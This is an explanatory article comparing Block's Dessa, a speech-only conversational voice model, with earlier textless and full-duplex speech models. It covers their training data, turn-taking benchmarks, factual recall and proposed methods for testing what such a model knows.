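Repeated units posed a problem. At 50 units a second, many units are the same as the one before, so a model can predict well simply by repeating itself. Earlier textless systems deleted the repeats, but doing so here would have put the two callers out of step. Nguyen and colleagues therefore kept the repeats in the input and scored the model only where a unit changed:

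L = −Σ log p(u_t | past) + Σ |d_t − d̂_t|

Both sums run over the two callers and over the steps where the unit u_t differs from the previous one. Here d_t is the unit's true duration and d̂_t is the model's estimate. The model learns separately what sound comes next and how long it lasts.

To test the model's timing, the researchers gave it the first 30 seconds of calls it hadn't heard before, had it continue each one for 90 seconds, and counted what happened. For comparison, they built a cascade whose text model was trained on transcripts of the calls.

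| Per minute | Real calls | dGSLM | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses within a turn | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Gaps between speakers | 7.5 | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| Overlaps | 6.5 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Seconds of overlap | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Laughs | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Words | 181 | 212 | 217 |

dGSLM talks a little too fast and overlaps too much, but it is far closer to real calls than the cascade. The link between the transformers matters a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from a simpler version of the model, the silence between speakers rose from 3.6 to 10.7 seconds a minute and the overlap from 1.7 to 6.1 seconds, because neither side could respond to the other.

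Block says that Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence, while other models wait and laugh on cue, and that nobody taught it to do this. In 2022, a textless model trained on ordinary telephone calls already laughed as often as the callers did, which makes Block's account quite believable.

People then rated short continuations from 1 to 5, once for how natural the interaction sounded and once for whether it made sense.

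| | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| dGSLM | 3.70 | 2.48 |
| Cascade | 2.38 | 2.70 |

The margins of error are about half a point, so the small difference between dGSLM and the cascade in meaningfulness scores could be chance. But the difference was large when Nguyen and colleagues used a text model to score transcripts of the continuations. Perplexity was 606 for dGSLM, 46 for the cascade and 65 for real calls. The researchers thought dGSLM's continuations made little sense because its units were short and it was trained on a small amount of speech.

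So 2,000 hours were enough to learn much of the timing of conversation, but far too few to learn what to say. This suggests that developers need two-channel recordings for only a small part of the training speech.

The project also used text to prepare its textless model. Nguyen and colleagues used Fisher's transcripts to find the stretches where somebody was speaking, and trained the encoder and vocoder on those stretches. The language model learned from the complete recordings.

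### Moshi and its written inner monologue

Two years later, Kyutai released Moshi, which made this approach work in live conversation. According to the survey *WavChat* (2024), Moshi processes the user's audio and its own side by side without marking turns. Moshi differs from dGSLM mainly because it relies on text.

As *RetroThinker* (2026) explains, Moshi works with three streams: the user's audio, its own audio, and a transcript of its own speech, which Kyutai calls the inner monologue. Every 80 milliseconds, a large transformer reads all three and predicts the next piece of the transcript. A smaller one then predicts the eight codes that the codec Mimi turns into sound. With w_t for the text and c_t,k for code k, one step is

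p(w_t | past) · ∏ p(c_t,k | w_t, c_t,1, …, c_t,k−1, past)

The formula omits a short delay between some of the codes. Because the text comes first, the model can select a word before generating its sound. Speech contains about four text tokens a second, but Moshi takes 12.5 steps a second, so roughly two-thirds of the text positions hold only padding even while it is speaking. Moshi processes the user's speech only as audio, without transcribing it.

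Moshi can respond quickly, with a theoretical delay of 160 milliseconds, or two steps, and a practical delay of about 200 milliseconds on one graphics processor, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

Moshi's training went from text to speech to conversation, an order that *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes. Chen and colleagues report that Kyutai started with a seven-billion-parameter text model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on seven million hours of transcribed audio. Kyutai next used recordings labelled with who spoke when, the 2,000 hours of Fisher calls, and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue that taught Moshi to behave as an assistant. The real two-channel recordings were a tiny fraction of the total.

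If Dessa has no inner monologue, it is considerably harder for it to make sense when it speaks, but it can still learn timing, since dGSLM did so without one.

### Whether hertz-dev learned from audio alone

Standard Intelligence, then a four-person company in San Francisco, released hertz-dev in 2024. Its developers tried training it both with and without a text model as the starting point. The model has 8.5 billion weights, and the company says on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that it was trained on 20 million hours of audio.

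The model takes eight steps a second and represents each step as a vector of 32 numbers. Standard Intelligence's *An Open Base Model for Conversational Speech* explains that the first 32 layers predict a coarse 15-bit summary of the next vector, and eight more layers use this summary to predict the vector itself. Only the first 32 layers can start from a text model. Standard Intelligence added the second channel late in training. In live use, the model reads both channels but returns only its own, with an average delay of 120 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

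The main version started from a text model, but there is also an audio-only version. The developer's page, si.inc, lists weights "initialized randomly and fully trained on audio latents", where the latents are the 32-number vectors. *Introducing hertz-dev*, an earlier announcement by Standard Intelligence, reports that both versions trained on 500 billion steps of audio. At eight steps a second, that is about 17 million hours, more than the highest estimate for Dessa, which is based on a text model that read 10 trillion words.

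It is unclear whether the model learned conversation from audio alone, for two reasons. First, the developers initially trained the 15-bit summaries to represent speech sounds, but they don't explain where the information about those sounds came from. If it came from transcripts, some text reached the model through its encoder. Second, the released code uses the audio-only weights only to generate a single channel. For two channels, as in live conversation, it always loads a different set, and the developers don't say whether that set started from a text model.

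### Is Dessa the first?

Block claims a first only for the combination of training on speech alone and realistic live conversation. Each part of this has a precedent:

| Model | Trained only on speech | Live conversation | Conversation makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM, 2022 | yes | not shown | rarely |
| Moshi, 2024 | no | yes | often |
| hertz-dev, audio-only version, 2024 | apparently | not shown | no ratings |
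| Dessa, 2026 | yes, by Block's account | yes, in Block's clips | in Block's clips |

None of the earlier models clearly meets all the conditions. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) supports Block's account by also naming dGSLM as the exception among full-duplex models, most of which build on text models.

Other researchers have also pursued this goal. The bibliography of *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) includes a work titled "Real-time textless dialogue generation". *NTPP* (2025) describes a two-channel model trained on about 140,000 hours of speech and then on Fisher, and calls its method textless. In that paper, "textless" means that the method needs no text aligned with the speech, so it could still start from a text model.

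The claim is probably true if "realistic" means that a conversation both flows well and makes sense. It would be much weaker if the word referred only to flow, because in 2022 dGSLM generated calls that flowed fairly similarly to real ones, though not with a live user. If Block is right, the advance is combining this kind of timing with enough language to make the system worth talking to.

### Where two-channel recordings come from

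A model like dGSLM needs training recordings that keep each speaker's audio separate. On a single track, an "mm-hm" is mixed into the other person's sentence, and the model can't learn to produce one voice while processing the other. But podcasts and online videos nearly always mix the speakers together, and telephone companies don't publish their customers' calls.

Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026), in *DuplexChat*, compare the public collections. Fisher has 2,000 hours with separate channels, and CallHome, a set of telephone calls in several languages, has about 300. One collection of YouTube speech has 370,000 hours, all of it mixed. To close this gap, they built software that turns podcasts into two-channel conversations. It works in four stages:

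1. It collects podcast feeds in the chosen language from a public index.
2. It discards music shows and episodes longer than three hours.
3. An existing program labels who speaks when. The software keeps stretches with exactly two speakers and drops those where one person does more than 80 per cent of the talking.
4. A separation model splits each stretch into one track per speaker and removes noise and echo.

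The result was 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese. The English audio came from about 2 per cent of the available feeds. If the other feeds yielded as much on average, English podcasts would provide about 14 million hours, which exceeds the lower estimates of how much speech Dessa used for training.

On automatic measures, the separated English tracks sounded cleaner than Fisher and kept the speakers apart about as well. They also contained plausible conversational behaviour:

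| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of speaker per minute | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Backchannels per minute | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Time when both people talk | 10% | 21% |
| Changes of speaker that overlap | 48% | 50% |

About half of speaker changes have no silence for a turn detector to find. At 12.5 steps a second, a new backchannel begins in only about one step in 240, so the model gets few examples in each hour of audio. The Japanese figures suggest that a model with perfect English timing would seem oddly quiet to Japanese listeners.

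The average clip lasts only 66 seconds, too short to teach a model how a long conversation develops. Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari have not yet tested whether a model trained on these recordings converses better. If the separator deletes a quiet "yeah" or puts it on the wrong track, the model will learn that error.

### Would a separator count as a pretrained model?

In *DialogueSidon*, Nakata, Saito and colleagues (2026) describe the separator they used. They took about 2,200 hours of two-channel telephone calls, mostly from Fisher, added noise and other damage to the tracks, and mixed them together. The model learned to recover the original tracks from the mixture. Since the two outputs have no natural order, the training compares them with the true tracks in both orders and uses the better match. A separator trained on a small number of real two-channel recordings can then split an almost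 unlimited number of mixed ones.

DialogueSidon depends on w2v-BERT 2.0, a self-supervised encoder trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. The separator uses this encoder to extract features from the mixture, predicts a compact description of each speaker with diffusion, and generates two new waveforms from the descriptions.

If Block used such a tool, the claim of "no pretrained models" could still hold in the narrow sense that Dessa's own weights started from random numbers. But it would be a more serious exception than using a speech recogniser to sort recordings, because a separator like this one produces the sound that the model learns from. The words and most of the timing would come from people, but another network would have rebuilt the voices, so "nothing but human conversation" would not be quite accurate.

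Block could have avoided the issue by training its own separator from scratch on two-channel calls, though perhaps with worse results. It could also have licensed recordings from a business that stores each caller separately, or taught Dessa language from millions of hours of mixed audio and timing from a few thousand hours of two-channel calls, much as Standard Intelligence added its second channel late. Block's web page presents each demonstration as two synchronized speaker tracks, but we can't infer anything about the training data from this, because any live conversation with a machine produces separate tracks for the microphone and the machine's output.

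### How current models perform

Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests from 2025, plays recordings of users to a model and analyses the model's audio output. It checks whether the model starts speaking when the user has finished, stays quiet when the user only pauses, backchannels at suitable moments, and answers sensibly after an interruption. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published results for D2, their method for converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, which they tried with several step lengths.

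| Model | Replies after the user's turn | Delay | Stays quiet during pauses | Answer after an interruption, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni with D2, 0.08-second steps | 99% | 0.52 s | 21% | 4.56 |
| Qwen3-Omni with D2, 1.04-second steps | 100% | 1.38 s | 62% | 4.84 |
| PersonaPlex | 99% | 0.35 s | 32% | 4.43 |
| Nemotron VoiceChat | 92% | 0.58 s | 60% | 3.97 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 76% | 1.92 s | 91% | 4.45 |
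| Moshi | 100% | 0.62 s | 0% | 3.40 |

No single column is enough to judge a model. Moshi always replied when the user had finished, but it also spoke in every pause, so it was probably just responding to silence. The other models mostly wait through pauses better but respond more slowly. MiniCPM-o 4.5 rarely interrupts a pause, but it takes nearly two seconds to answer and sometimes doesn't answer at all. No model in the comparison both responds as quickly as a person and reliably waits through pauses.

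All of these models rely on text. *PersonaPlex*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, compares several systems and includes results for dGSLM. In the table, "takes over" means that the model started a turn when it should have stayed quiet or only backchannelled.

| Model | Takes over in real pauses | Takes over instead of backchannelling | Backchannel frequency | Answer after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
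| dGSLM | 94% | 69% | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| Moshi | 98% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.77 |
| Gemini | 31% | 9% | 0.012 | 3.38 |
| PersonaPlex, experimental | 66% | 33% | 0.025 | 4.21 |
| PersonaPlex, released | 43% | 27% | 0.042 | 4.29 |

dGSLM's answers were almost worthless, but it backchannelled 15 times as often as Moshi and slightly more often than Google's Gemini. NVIDIA also added 1,217 hours of Fisher calls to the training of the released PersonaPlex, and it backchannelled more and interrupted fewer pauses than the experimental version. NVIDIA changed the synthetic voices at the same time, so the calls may not deserve all the credit. Still, both results fit Block's explanation that Dessa learned when to backchannel from real conversation.

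Systems can also learn when to speak from sources other than real conversation. Chen and colleagues kept a multimodal language model's original weights fixed and trained small additions to it for about 30 processor-hours. At every step, their system chooses between words and special symbols for pausing, taking the floor or giving it up, and a fixed set of rules blocks impossible choices. Among the open systems they compared, it was the least likely to interrupt a pause and backchannelled most often. Developers can also inspect and restrict its timing choices, whereas in dGSLM and Moshi the timing is part of the predicted sound. Dessa may well share that drawback, since Block says it learned its timing from recordings.

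### What Dessa would need to show

Scores from different teams are hard to compare. Chang and colleagues gave Moshi's answers after an interruption 3.40, while NVIDIA gave them 0.77 on nominally the same test. A useful evaluation of Dessa would test it alongside PersonaPlex and a few other models, using the same recordings and scoring. It would have to report both how well a model handles pauses and how quickly it replies, because a model can improve at either one by getting worse at the other. Running the test on the laptop that Block names would also show how fast Dessa responds on it.

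Recorded users can't stop talking when the model interrupts, or laugh when it laughs. Full-Duplex-Bench v2 replaces them with an automated examiner that keeps the conversation going over several turns. A count like the one Nguyen and colleagues made would be just as informative for Dessa. Researchers could record a few hundred ordinary conversations between people and Dessa, keep all of them, and compare the pauses, overlaps, laughs and backchannels with those in calls between two people. Block's clips can't support this comparison because they were hand-picked.

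Block also says that Dessa "knows when to cut in". Züfle and colleagues observe that evaluations mostly test how a model reacts to the user, and seldom test whether it interrupts or backchannels on its own. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026) is an attempt to test this proactive behaviour. A good test would also need moments when a considerate person would keep quiet, because a model that interrupts constantly will sometimes interrupt at the right time.

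## What facts a model can learn from conversation alone

Block writes that Dessa learned a surprising number of facts for a model that learned only from raw audio. The only public evidence for this is in Dessa's clips.

### The film, the guessing game and the produce worker

In one clip, a person forgets a film title in the middle of a sentence and Dessa supplies it. Dessa had the title stored in its weights and recalled it from a partial description. This is probably the easiest kind of recall for a model trained on conversation, because people often forget titles and their friends fill them in. When a friend says "oh, *Jaws*", the recording has the title straight after the description, which suits a model that learns by predicting what comes next. But friends mostly help each other with films they have both seen, so the clip is little evidence of how well Dessa recalls obscure ones.

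In the guessing game with a Block intern, Dessa named the everyday object on the first try twice in a row, according to Caffier. Dessa must have learned how people describe ordinary things and what they use them for. How impressive this is depends on how far the clues narrowed the answer. If each clue left five reasonable candidates, random guessing among them would get both right in one game out of 25 on average, and a company that chooses which clips to release could choose that game.

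Dessa then kept guessing after the intern told it that it had won. It must have learned what "you got it" means from hearing it many times, but it failed to use the remark to work out that the game was over. Most guesses in real games are wrong and are followed by another guess, and this pattern may have outweighed the intern's remark. Remembering that a description goes with an object and keeping track of the last half minute of conversation are separate abilities, and a model can be much better at the first.

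In the oddest clip, Dessa speaks in a different voice, with what Caffier describes as the cadence of an African American man. Asked how he is, the speaker says he is tired from his job picking produce and talks about his newborn son, Darius Johnson. Dessa has no job or son, but people in its recordings presumably did and mentioned them when asked how they were, so a model that imitates them will too. Caffier noticed that the speaker doesn't seem to give the baby as a reason for his tiredness, which a real new father would be unlikely to leave out. The details may also show that Dessa has learned to associate certain jobs and names with certain ways of speaking, and a model could easily pick up stereotypes like that.

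The same process could have produced both the film title and the baby, because training by prediction rewards whatever usually comes next. The right title usually follows a description of a famous film, but a question about someone's family has thousands of plausible answers. Dessa produces one of these and may sound as sure of it as of the film title.

### How prediction stores a fact

Suppose Dessa predicts speech units, which Block has not confirmed, and its audio includes someone saying "the capital of France is Paris". At 25 units a second, "Paris" takes about ten units, and only the first one or two are hard to predict. A model that hasn't learned the capital has to spread its probability for those units over many possible words. If learning the fact raises the probability of the right unit from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that unit falls by log 90, or 4.5. This is a big improvement, but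 it occurs only when somebody mentions the capital of France.

Each time somebody says that Paris is the capital of France, training changes the weights slightly so that "capital" and "France" together make "Paris" more likely. According to research summarised by Bojie Li (2026) in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, certain layers of a transformer store such links like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input retrieves the information associated with it. Each change is tiny, and later sentences change the same weights for other reasons, so a fact mostly fades after one mention but gets stronger if it keeps coming up.

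Training also separates general facts from private ones through repetition. In a single recording, "the capital of France is Paris" and "my sister's dog is Biscuit" look much the same, but learning the second almost never helps with other people's conversations, as learning the first does.

Repetition is harder for a model to learn from in speech, because a name sounds slightly different each time and the model must recognise every version as the same name. If it treats "Horrocks" from two speakers as two unrelated strings of sound, a fact that both speakers mention becomes two separate facts with one example each. This affects rare names most, because they have few repetitions to begin with.

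### How many times a model must hear it

The best measurements come from text models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They turned these details into short biographies and trained models on them from random weights. Because they drew the details at random, they could calculate how much information each one contained. A birth date drawn from 200 years of 12 months and 28 days contains log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. All the details for one person contain about 47 bits.

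Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The higher figure held across models of different sizes and designs. Varying the wording of a fact, rather than repeating the same sentence, made little difference.

By these figures, Dessa should have plenty of capacity to store facts. At 1 bit per weight, a model with four billion weights could store the details of 85 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion weights, at 2 bits each, could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

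Compressing Dessa to run on a laptop might use up some of that room. When Allen-Zhu and Li compressed their models to eight bits a weight, the models kept all their facts, but at four bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. Kyutai reports a similar loss in *Moshi*. Four-bit compression lowered the finished Moshi's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, by 7.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for Helium, the text model that Moshi started from. An automatic rating of Moshi's audio hardly changed. If Block compressed Dessa this much, Dessa could have lost facts without anyone hearing a difference.

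Dessa is more likely to be short of repetitions. The table shows how common a fact must be for Dessa to hear it often enough to learn it in a single pass through the training data, assuming the data contains 33 billion words, one three-hundredth of 10 trillion. The last column is for someone who hears three hours of similar talk a day.

| Times the model meets the fact | In 10 trillion words of text | In 33 billion spoken words | How often the person hears it |
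|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in 10 billion words | once in 33 million words | every 3 years |
| 100 | once in 100 billion words | once in 330 million words | every 34 years |

Dessa could plausibly learn anything that people hear every few years, such as the capital of France or the name of the film with the shark. It would be less reliable on things they hear once or twice in a lifetime. The text model can learn facts 300 times rarer.

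This estimate is probably too generous for real conversation. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk. For facts repeated 100 times in training, the model's capacity for useful knowledge fell to a twentieth of what it was without the junk. With 300 repetitions it fell to a third, and with 1,000 to about three quarters. Most talk is junk by that standard, such as who is picking up the children or what a colleague said on Thursday. Adding a label to the start of the useful texts reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and on the web an address like wikipedia.org can serve as that label. Speech has no web addresses, but the acoustics of a lecture hall or a radio studio might conceivably serve the same purpose.

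Larger models also learn rarer facts. Bojie Li tested 93 text models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on obscure questions and found that every tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same amount. Li proposes that each model remembers most facts above a certain frequency and few below it, and that this cutoff is lower for larger models. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. This makes it doubtful that clever training could give a model small enough to run on a laptop the knowledge of a very large one.

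All these results come from text models. A speech model also has to use its weights for accents, voices and timing, so it probably stores fewer facts per weight, but how many fewer is unknown.

### How speech models do on quiz questions

Researchers usually test the knowledge of speech models with three sets of spoken questions. *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (2024) gives an example from each: the capital of France (LlamaQuestions), the governor of Ohio in 2011 (Web Questions), and the actor who plays Bubble in the British sitcom *Absolutely Fabulous* (TriviaQA). The paper's model, which was trained on text as well as speech, got the first two right. Its third reply, worded without any sign of doubt, named "Julia Steiner" and described her as an American actor, singer and dancer. The correct answer is Jane Horrocks.

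Kyutai compared several systems on these tests. The table shows each system's percentage of correct answers and what is known about its use of text.

| Model | Text in training | Web Questions | LlamaQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhotia and colleagues | none | 1.5 | 4.0 | – |
| AudioLM | none | 2.3 | 7.0 | – |
| TWIST, 7 billion weights | warm start | 1.1 | 0.5 | – |
| Moshi without its written monologue | probably a warm start | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
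| SpeechGPT | warm start, writes its answer first | 6.5 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Spectron | writes its answer first | 6.1 | 22.9 | – |
| Moshi | warm start, writes as it speaks | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium, answering in writing | text only | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

Kyutai's "audio only" label for the first four models is misleading about how they learned. TWIST started from a pretrained text model, and the version of Moshi without the monologue probably did too, because Kyutai started the models in its related experiments from Helium, its own text model.

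That leaves two models that learned without text, and the better one answered 7 per cent of the easiest questions correctly. Such low scores can understate what a model knows. Both models learned from audiobooks, where a question is more often part of a story than a request for information, so a model asked for the capital of France may continue the story instead of answering. TWIST got only one LlamaQuestions item in 200 right, even though the text model it started from had surely been trained on many mentions of Paris.

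Adding the written monologue roughly tripled Moshi's score on all three tests. Perhaps the version without it had many of the same facts in its weights but couldn't turn them into spoken answers. Practice with text may also have kept the model from forgetting facts. Some evidence supports this second explanation. Kyutai had spent half of Moshi's main training on plain text, and leaving that out lowered the TriviaQA score from 22.8 to 18.3. The LlamaQuestions score fell by only one point, which fits the idea that models forget rarer facts first.

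Moshi scored less than half as well as Helium on TriviaQA. It had trouble with questions in a written style, such as "On the human body, a keloid is a type of what?" (a scar), and with a two-sentence question about the novel *Jaws*. Kyutai attributes this to Moshi's final training, which used conversational dialogues. Dessa learned only from conversation, so a written quiz would probably underestimate its knowledge too.

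Newer scores are higher in places, but they come from systems that use text. *MoST* (2026) describes a model of speech and text that gets 74.8 per cent on LlamaQuestions when it answers in writing and 62.6 per cent when it answers aloud, almost the same as Moshi in 2024. Wizwand, a website that gathers benchmark results, lists seven systems in *Spoken Question Answering on TriviaQA (speech score, text score)*, all of them built on text models. Its results from May 2026 include these:

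| System | TriviaQA, written answer | TriviaQA, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 45.1 | 28.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 39.1 | 26.5 |
| Moshi | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| CF-Duplex | 19.6 | 18.1 |

Every system in the table does worse when it speaks. Scoring errors may explain part of the drop, because researchers often transcribe the speech before checking it, and transcription software can garble an unusual name.

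Scores for the same model also vary enough between evaluations that a gap of a few points between two papers means very little. Moshi's spoken score on TriviaQA is 16.7 in this list and 22.8 in Kyutai's paper. Its average over the three tests is 37.2 by Kyutai's figures but 45.1 in Wizwand's *Speech-to-Speech Question-Answering on Average (LlamaQ, TriviaQA, WebQ)*. The leading system there in January 2026, DiffuSpeech, had 50.6. *Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (2025) uses another team's figures for Moshi because Kyutai's appear too low.

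In *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI*, NVIDIA reports that its full-duplex model VoiceChat averages 55.1 on VoiceBench. This score isn't a good guide to what a speech-only model could know, because VoiceBench mixes factual questions with tests of following instructions and resisting trick requests, and the score is for VoiceChat's written output.

Dessa was probably trained on far more speech than AudioLM, and people in conversation answer each other's questions, so it would probably score above 7 per cent on LlamaQuestions. It is unclear whether it would come close to Moshi's 62 per cent.

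### What people say aloud

The facts a model can learn also depend on what people bother to say. Friends rarely tell each other that Paris is the capital of France, because both know it. They mention Paris in passing, as a place someone flew to or found expensive, and the model has to infer the fact from hints like these.

Donald Hayes and Margaret Ahrens measured a related difference in 1988 by counting rare words (those outside the 10,000 most common in English) in print and in speech. Anne Cunningham and Keith Stanovich made the counts widely known in *What Reading Does for the Mind* (1998).

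| Source | Rare words per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific articles | 128 |
| Newspapers | 68 |
| Books for adults | 53 |
| Children's books | 31 |
| Expert witnesses in court | 28 |
| Popular evening television for adults | 23 |
| College graduates talking with friends or spouses | 17 |

Even children's books use rare words nearly twice as often as graduates do in conversation. If we take newspapers as typical of a text model's training data, a model trained on 300 times fewer words, all from conversation, gets about 1,200 times fewer rare ones. The counts are decades old and measure vocabulary, not facts. But explaining what a keloid is without saying "keloid" is hard, so the model can't learn much about a subject whose words never come up.

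The low rate of rare words in conversation has more to do with the occasion than with speech itself. Expert witnesses use rare words far more often when they speak than friends do. Someone reading a newspaper aloud for an hour would say about 600 rare words, compared with 160 in an hour of friendly talk. Lectures, documentaries and audiobooks contain knowledge from writing, because somebody wrote the script or studied the books first. A model trained on these recordings could accurately be called textless even if much of what it learned came from writing.

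Block's phrase "nothing but human conversation" seems to exclude audiobooks and lectures, but not an interview with a historian, which is also a conversation and may be full of names and dates. Nobody outside Block knows what kind of conversations Dessa's recordings mostly contained. If they were mostly podcasts, Dessa could have learned a great deal about history, medicine and business, whereas private telephone calls would have taught it more about everyday matters such as dentist appointments.

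### What Dessa probably knows

Dessa should be best at topics people discuss all the time, such as food, illness, work, money, relationships, popular films and well-known places. It may also be good at everyday advice, which Block demonstrates in another clip, because people often tell each other things like to put ice on a sprain or to find a new job before leaving the old one. They also repeat false claims, such as that antibiotics help with a cold. Writing has plenty of errors too, but editors correct some of them, as in encyclopedias, whereas nobody checks most conversations. A model trained to predict speech learns what people usually say, including their common mistakes.

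A model trained only on conversation will be weak on rare names and may be worse on exact figures. Bojie Li calculates that storing a founding year takes about nine bits, even when the possibilities are limited to the last 500 years or so. In conversation people often say "sometime in the eighties", which supplies fewer than six of those bits. A model could therefore train on hundreds of mentions of a company and still not learn the year it was founded. People are probably similarly vague about prices, distances and doses.

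Technical subjects are also poorly covered because engineers and surgeons discuss their work in detail mostly in meetings and operating theatres, and few of those conversations end up in a public collection. When an expert goes on a podcast, the host usually asks for a simple explanation.

A model trained this way also has no direct access to writing. People sometimes spell words aloud, so Dessa may know the spelling "Smyth" as a series of spoken letter names. It can't read a sign or notice that a word looks misspelled. Hardly anyone reads program code aloud, so Dessa has had little chance to learn it. Someone who wanted help with a 3,000-word contract would have to read it to Dessa for 20 minutes. A text-based assistant can make up for gaps in its memory by searching the web, but Dessa would need other software to turn the results into sound.

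### How to tell knowledge from fluent guessing

Listening to Dessa is a poor way to judge which facts it has learned. SmartArena's *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026) notes that a smooth rhythm can hide a factual error. The problem predates Dessa. When the programmer Simon Willison tried to talk to Moshi about California brown pelicans in 2024, it responded with made-up remarks about California condors, which a listener unfamiliar with the birds might have accepted.

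Li's test for text models is a good template. It has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and Li removed those a model could answer by reasoning. To get credit for knowing a computer scientist, a model has to name the person's field and something checkable, such as a paper or a co-author. Li found that a text model is a bad source of hard questions, since about 82 per cent of those it wrote fell into the two easiest levels regardless of instructions. The harder questions came from databases.

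A test of Dessa's factual knowledge should group facts by how often people say them aloud, rather than how often they appear on the web. Researchers could estimate this without Block's recordings by transcribing a large collection of podcasts and counting how often a subject and its answer occur close together. If Dessa learned facts by hearing them repeatedly, its accuracy should fall steadily from the most common group to the rarest.

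People should ask the questions in ordinary spoken language, in several voices and with some background noise. VoxEval, a knowledge test by Cui, Jiao and colleagues (2025), already uses speech for both questions and answers and varies how the questions sound. Graders should work from checked transcripts so that a warm voice doesn't raise the score.

Dessa will get some answers right by luck. To measure how many, researchers can score its answers a second time against the correct answers to other questions of the same kind. If Dessa says "1986" whenever someone asks for a year, the two scores will be about the same. Only the difference between them counts as knowledge.

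Researchers should also ask the model about films and people that don't exist. A model that can't distinguish facts it has learned from plausible guesses would name a director for an invented film as readily as for *Jaws*, while one that can would hesitate. But an answer of "I don't know" doesn't prove that Dessa lacks the fact. Dessa was trained on recordings of thousands of people saying the phrase about things they didn't know, so it may say it in response to a question it could have answered, just because people say it often.

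Dessa can apparently take on different voices with different lives, such as the produce worker's, so researchers could also check its answers by asking each voice the same questions in separate conversations. The voices may well have different jobs, but if they also disagree about who directed a film, Dessa is probably making up the answer to suit the voice it is using.

The most sensitive test would skip the spoken answers and look at probabilities, as the word and grammar tests do. It would require Block to let researchers see the probabilities, and it assumes that Dessa calculates them in a usable form. In *Absolutely Fabulous*, Jane Horrocks plays Bubble and Jennifer Saunders plays Edina. Researchers would record each actor's name once, join it to a sentence about each character, and calculate

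D = log p(Horrocks | Bubble) + log p(Saunders | Edina) − log p(Saunders | Bubble) − log p(Horrocks | Edina)

If Saunders's name merely appeared more often in the training audio, a model might give it a probability of 0.3 for both characters and give Horrocks's name 0.02 for both, which makes D zero. If the model has learned the cast, it gives the right pairings higher probabilities and D is positive. Each recorded name appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the effects of its fame, length and clarity largely cancel out. With a few thousand such pairs, researchers could detect facts that Dessa has learned but can't express in conversation.

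Block has the recordings, so it could transcribe them, train a text model of the same size on the transcripts and give both models the same questions. If the text model did much better, Dessa would be missing facts because it has to learn them from sound. If both did equally badly, the facts were never in the conversations.

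## Emotion in the voice, and control without written instructions

A transcript of Dessa's recordings would keep nearly all the facts that people mentioned, but not how they said them. Block's example is the sentence "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its processors). Its meaning depends on which word the speaker stresses:

| Stressed word | What the speaker implies | Likely next words |
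|---|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it | "Tom did" |
| say | I only hinted at it | "but I did wonder" |
| she | Somebody else stole it | "it was her brother" |
| stole | She got it some other way | "she borrowed it" |
| my | It was another person's code | "it was yours" |

An ordinary transcript has the same words in every case. It also leaves out sarcasm, sighs and a trembling voice.

### How tone helps a model predict speech

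Suppose a model has only the words, and gives "it was her brother" a probability of one third because two other continuations are equally likely. Its loss is 1.10. If the model can also detect the stress on "she", it might raise the probability to 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.11. Training therefore pushes a textless model to learn what stress means, although nobody labels the stressed words. It also pushes the model to learn how tone affects replies, because in recorded conversations "what happened?" probably follows a shaky "I'm fine" more often than a cheerful one.

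This works only if the model's units preserve pitch, loudness and timing, and the early textless systems discarded most of that. Kharitonov, Lee and colleagues (2021) restored some of it in *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling*. They used 100 HuBERT units with the repeats removed and added each unit's duration and pitch. They measured pitch as log(f/f̄), where f is the pitch of the sound and f̄ is the speaker's average, so high and low voices with the same melody get similar numbers.

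Adding these numbers to the input lowered the average loss on the next unit from 1.522 to 1.336 (perplexity from 4.6 to 3.8). With the numbers delayed by one unit, the loss was 1.441, so more than half of the benefit came from the sound just before the one being predicted. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about pronunciation rather than meaning. For example, English speakers hold the vowel longer in "bead" than in "beat", so the vowel's length helps predict the consonant after it.

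The researchers also trained larger models on 6,000 hours of audiobooks and had them continue three-second openings. With prosody in the input, the correlation between the average pitches of the opening and the continuation was 0.49, close to the 0.52 in real speech. Without it, the correlation was 0.09. For tempo, the correlations were 0.34 with prosody, 0.18 without it and 0.46 in real speech.

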